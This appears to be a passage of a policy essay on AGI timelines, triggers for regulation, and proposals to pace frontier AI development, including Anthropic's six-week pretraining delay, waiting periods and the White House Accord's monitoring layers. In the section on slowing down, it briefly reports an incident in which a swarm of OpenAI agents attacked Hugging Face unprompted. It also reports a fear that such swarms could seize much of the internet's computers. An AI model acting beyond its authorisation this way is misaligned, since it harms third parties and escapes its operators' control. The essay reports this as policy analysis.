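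Cheap measures can also add up to an expensive programme. If twenty measures cost 1 unit each and all guard against the same 20 units of loss, each looks worthwhile alone, but once one of them works, the other nineteen prevent no further loss. Sarma and colleagues point out that the downsides of too much precaution are easy to overlook because they are spread out and delayed. For example, nobody can count the research projects that a rule discouraged.

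### Extra weight for early dates

A more careful argument for concentrating on early dates is that only work done soon can help if AGI comes soon. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of AGI in 2030 and an 80 percent chance in 2045, and a small team can spend next year preparing for either. Preparing for 2030 would prevent 5 units of loss if AGI comes then, because few other people would have time to help. Preparing for 2045 would prevent only 1 unit if AGI comes then, because thousands of people will have worked on the problem by that time. The expected benefit is therefore 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit for 2030 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units for 2045, although the later date is four times as likely.

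The conclusion depends on the team being five times as useful in the early scenario, and often it won't be. For example, a project that takes five years will finish too late if AGI arrives in three. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, so they advise starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly. Forethought's doubts about whether short timelines offer more influence also apply here. The advantage of focusing on the early scenario also shrinks as more people do so, because preparing for AGI in 2028 eventually becomes less neglected than preparing for it in 2045.

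Planners can give early dates extra weight when choosing projects, but this shouldn't change anyone's forecast. A planner whose median forecast for AGI is 2040 can reasonably spend most of this year's budget preparing for the chance that it arrives by 2030. If that planner then tells a legislature to expect AGI by 2030, legislators may give the early date extra weight again, so that it is counted twice. They will also have good reason to stop listening to the planner if 2030 passes without AGI.

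### Robust measures and bets on a date

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with robust measures, which are worth taking whenever AGI arrives. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. These would still be useful if AGI came from methods nobody uses today.

Other policies depend on assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Strict safety requirements in the near term make most sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if AGI is some way off. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly and plan when to revisit them. The table applies their distinction to four policies.

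| Policy | If AGI comes by 2030 | If AGI comes in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring staff who can test frontier models | Useful, if hiring starts now | Useful |
| Setting up forums for talks between countries | Useful, though a treaty might come too late | Useful |
| Imposing strict safety requirements on labs now | Could prevent a disaster | Mostly a cost |
| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs | Could leave many workers unprotected | Avoids retraining people for the wrong work |

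A government can wait to pay for retraining until people start losing their jobs, but it needs the legislation, the budget and the training places beforehand, and those take years to set up. If AI replaced a wide range of office jobs quickly, there might also be no comparable jobs to retrain people for.

Sarma and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that governments should support AI research, talent and computing infrastructure whatever they believe about timelines. They rightly point out that research programmes and data centres take years to mature and that stopping and starting is wasteful. But they also acknowledge that funding can accelerate AI, so this spending may change when AGI arrives as well as prepare for it. Someone who thinks early AGI would be a disaster therefore has no reason to think the spending is a good policy whatever the timeline.

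### Triggers, and how early to set them

A government can also avoid betting on a date by agreeing on triggers, observable events that start a review or bring a stronger rule into force. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They say either event should make planners revise the assumptions behind late dates.

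By December 2026 it was already hard to say whether either event had happened. The best models managed about a week's work on METR's tests but, according to Greenblatt, could complete much longer projects when the work was easy to check. AI writes well over half of the code at some labs but does very little of the planning, so its share of "AI research" depends on what one counts. A usable trigger has to specify the test, the success rate and who does the measuring. Someone other than the lab should do the measuring, because the lab may not want the trigger to be met.

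Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They note that AI has passed professional exams and one benchmark after another without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. They think the right thresholds are hard to set in advance, people argue about what a result means, and the best response depends on unforeseen circumstances. These are good reasons for a trigger to force a review rather than impose a particular rule. But no government had promised to act when AI reached those past milestones, so the fact that governments ignored them is also an argument for committing in advance.

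A trigger can also go off too late. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 500 hours, that the length of these tasks doubles every 3.6 months, as it did in METR's latest data, and that a government needs three years to respond. Three years is ten doublings, so the trigger has to be at

500 hours ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ half an hour

Models passed that level before the end of 2025. A government that set its trigger at two working weeks, or 80 hours, would have about nine and a half months before AI reached 500 hours.

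If the legislature had already passed the stronger rule, and a regulator needed only three months to bring it into force, the trigger could be set at about 280 hours. Triggers are therefore most useful when most of the work is done beforehand. The 500-hour figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one, so a sensible government would leave a wide margin.

Checking once a year would be far too slow at this pace, since the tasks would get about ten times longer between reviews. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators in real time, more like the way a trading firm watches markets than the way agencies usually forecast technology. Even then, a trigger based on public models could miss a lab with a much better private model.

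### Moving the date

Policy can also change when AGI arrives, which the calculations so far have left out. If AGI within five years would be 20 units worse than a later arrival, a policy that lowers its chance from 40 to 30 percent is worth 2 units, even if nobody prepares in any other way.

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As a rough guide, suppose that a year's delay means losing one year of AI's benefits and that a catastrophe would mean losing a hundred years of them. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point.

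*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by lab employees, treats the pace of AI as something people could control but can't yet. Its 1,386 signatories include Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who forecasts even odds of AGI by 2028, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down. They say that these tools don't exist and that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that Anthropic endorsed the request as a company.

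This modest request easily passes the 5 percent test, since developing a way to slow down requires much less sacrifice than slowing down. Several signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

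By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown. He cited the faster pace of research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

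His plan has three steps. First, every frontier lab gives embedded outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing. The steps can overlap, but a company can take only the first on its own.

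Amodei's case for the plan depends on his claim that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are needed and doubts that one or two would be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Nobody has aligned such a system, so neither can cite a precedent. But they agree that more time would help, so their disagreement matters more for how long a slowdown should last than for whether to have one.

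### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three.

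None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. They could slow a company down if an auditor found a serious problem and the board insisted on fixing it first, but the accord doesn't legally require this. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. New York's RAISE Act is stricter in that it allows fines for companies that break their own safety frameworks.

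Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, who had signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. It could therefore become groundwork for regulation or a reason to delay it. No federal law has followed so far.

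### Anthropic's delay and how much time it gains

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.

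Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks because it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

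The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff can keep improving algorithms and running experiments with existing models, then apply what they learn when pretraining starts in January.

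A rough calculation shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose the new model would have made research 6 percent faster than the old one does. Working without it for 42 days then costs the lab 0.06 × 42, or about two and a half days of progress. (The 6 percent is made up for illustration, and the project's model is much more complicated.)

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend that considerably.

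Lifland expects a waiting period to have more effect than the six-week delay, because it applies again with each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made their own estimates using the AI Futures Project's latest model. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
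| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
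| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

All of these are far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, if Anthropic trains six more generations of models before it loses the ability to stop them, the 14-day waits add up to only 84 days.

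The estimates in the table aren't independent. They all come from models by one group, whose forecasts badly underestimated how much AI would speed up research by this autumn. Lifland says the results vary widely around each median. His figures for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei proposed it for models with "significantly greater capabilities". The gain from Amodei's rule could therefore be smaller, unless the agency extended the wait.

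A delay can gain more than time. If Anthropic's better security stops someone from stealing the weights of its next model, the six weeks will have been worthwhile even if AGI arrives no later. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be turning to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. That is hard to rule out from outside, but an embedded evaluator could check.

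Slowing AI by years would take measures that limit research itself. Lifland favours caps on the computing power that labs may use for AI research. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a set perplexity until people reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

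A limit on how well pretrained models may predict text would work like a trigger in reverse, because evidence of safety would lift it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think the limit would help, but less than other methods (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). It wouldn't cover improvements made after pretraining, and developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable while predicting ordinary text badly.

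The AI Futures Project's own proposal is much more ambitious. In July the group called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, partly by slowing research and making labs disclose more, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group has some of the earliest forecasts of superintelligence and one of the latest target dates. These are consistent because its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

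### Rivals and China

The most common objection to slowing down is that others won't. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow there, compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since no company wants to slow down without some assurance that its rivals won't take advantage. Investors also make it harder to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown.

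Some people think a careful company needs its lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that only companies with a lead can afford costly precautions, so if the leaders paused, riskier companies would catch up. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect the views in it.) The blogger Scott Alexander similarly wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful labs build dangerous AI first, spend their lead making it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as an open race for dominance. In both cases, people who believe they are the good guys speed up. ("SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the policy that Alexander opposes.)

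A lab could also pause conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else pauses. This limits the lab's losses, since a company that stops for six weeks loses only about six weeks of its lead. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which companies rarely do.

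A slowdown of a year or two risks losing the American lead over China in a way that a pause of a few weeks doesn't. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the longer slowdown could use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause anyway, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

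Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for judging the US position by its computing power rather than by a lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers. On this view, the US could slow down now and still move faster later. The argument depends on whether export controls keep working and whether American companies can use their computing power as effectively as China, which might pool its own.

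Parrack's argument may reassure the United States, but not China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States will have to threaten to slow China's progress to get a mutual deal. The Baruch Plan had the same problem in 1946. A larger and more lasting American lead therefore makes it safer for the United States to slow down, but leaves China with less to gain by agreeing to do the same.

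### Who sets the pace, and what the time is for

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release or its use inside a company, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him about letting states exceed the minimum and about liability, but finds Anthropic's overall approach to safety "woefully inadequate".

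In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity should set the pace, rather than labs or national governments. That would answer the complaint that a few executives are choosing the speed for everyone else. But someone would have to organise the assembly and give it time to deliberate, and governments would still have to enforce its decisions. If AGI is two years away, the assembly might be ready too late, so whether this proposal works also depends on the date.

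The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with very little preparation, while the employees' statement says the world lacks the tools. Both claims can be true because giving orders to a few companies at home is much easier than verifying what China is doing. If the project is right, the main obstacle inside the United States is political.

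Extra time helps only if people use it. In the earlier example, a good rule took effect in 2029, a year after governments had lost control. If the loss of control were delayed by two or three days, or even four months, the rule would still come too late. A delay of a full year would let it take effect just in time, provided that legislators had started work in 2026.

Legislators might not use the time a delay gives them, because the delay also makes the problem seem less urgent. Those who expect AGI in 2028 might begin drafting laws at once, while those who hear that the labs have slowed down might turn to something else for a year. Researchers can waste the time too, for example by spending a pause preparing a larger training run for the day it ends. An agreement to slow down could guard against this by stating what has to happen before development speeds up again, such as a new regulator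 being ready to test models or outside evaluators confirming that a lab can monitor its own systems.
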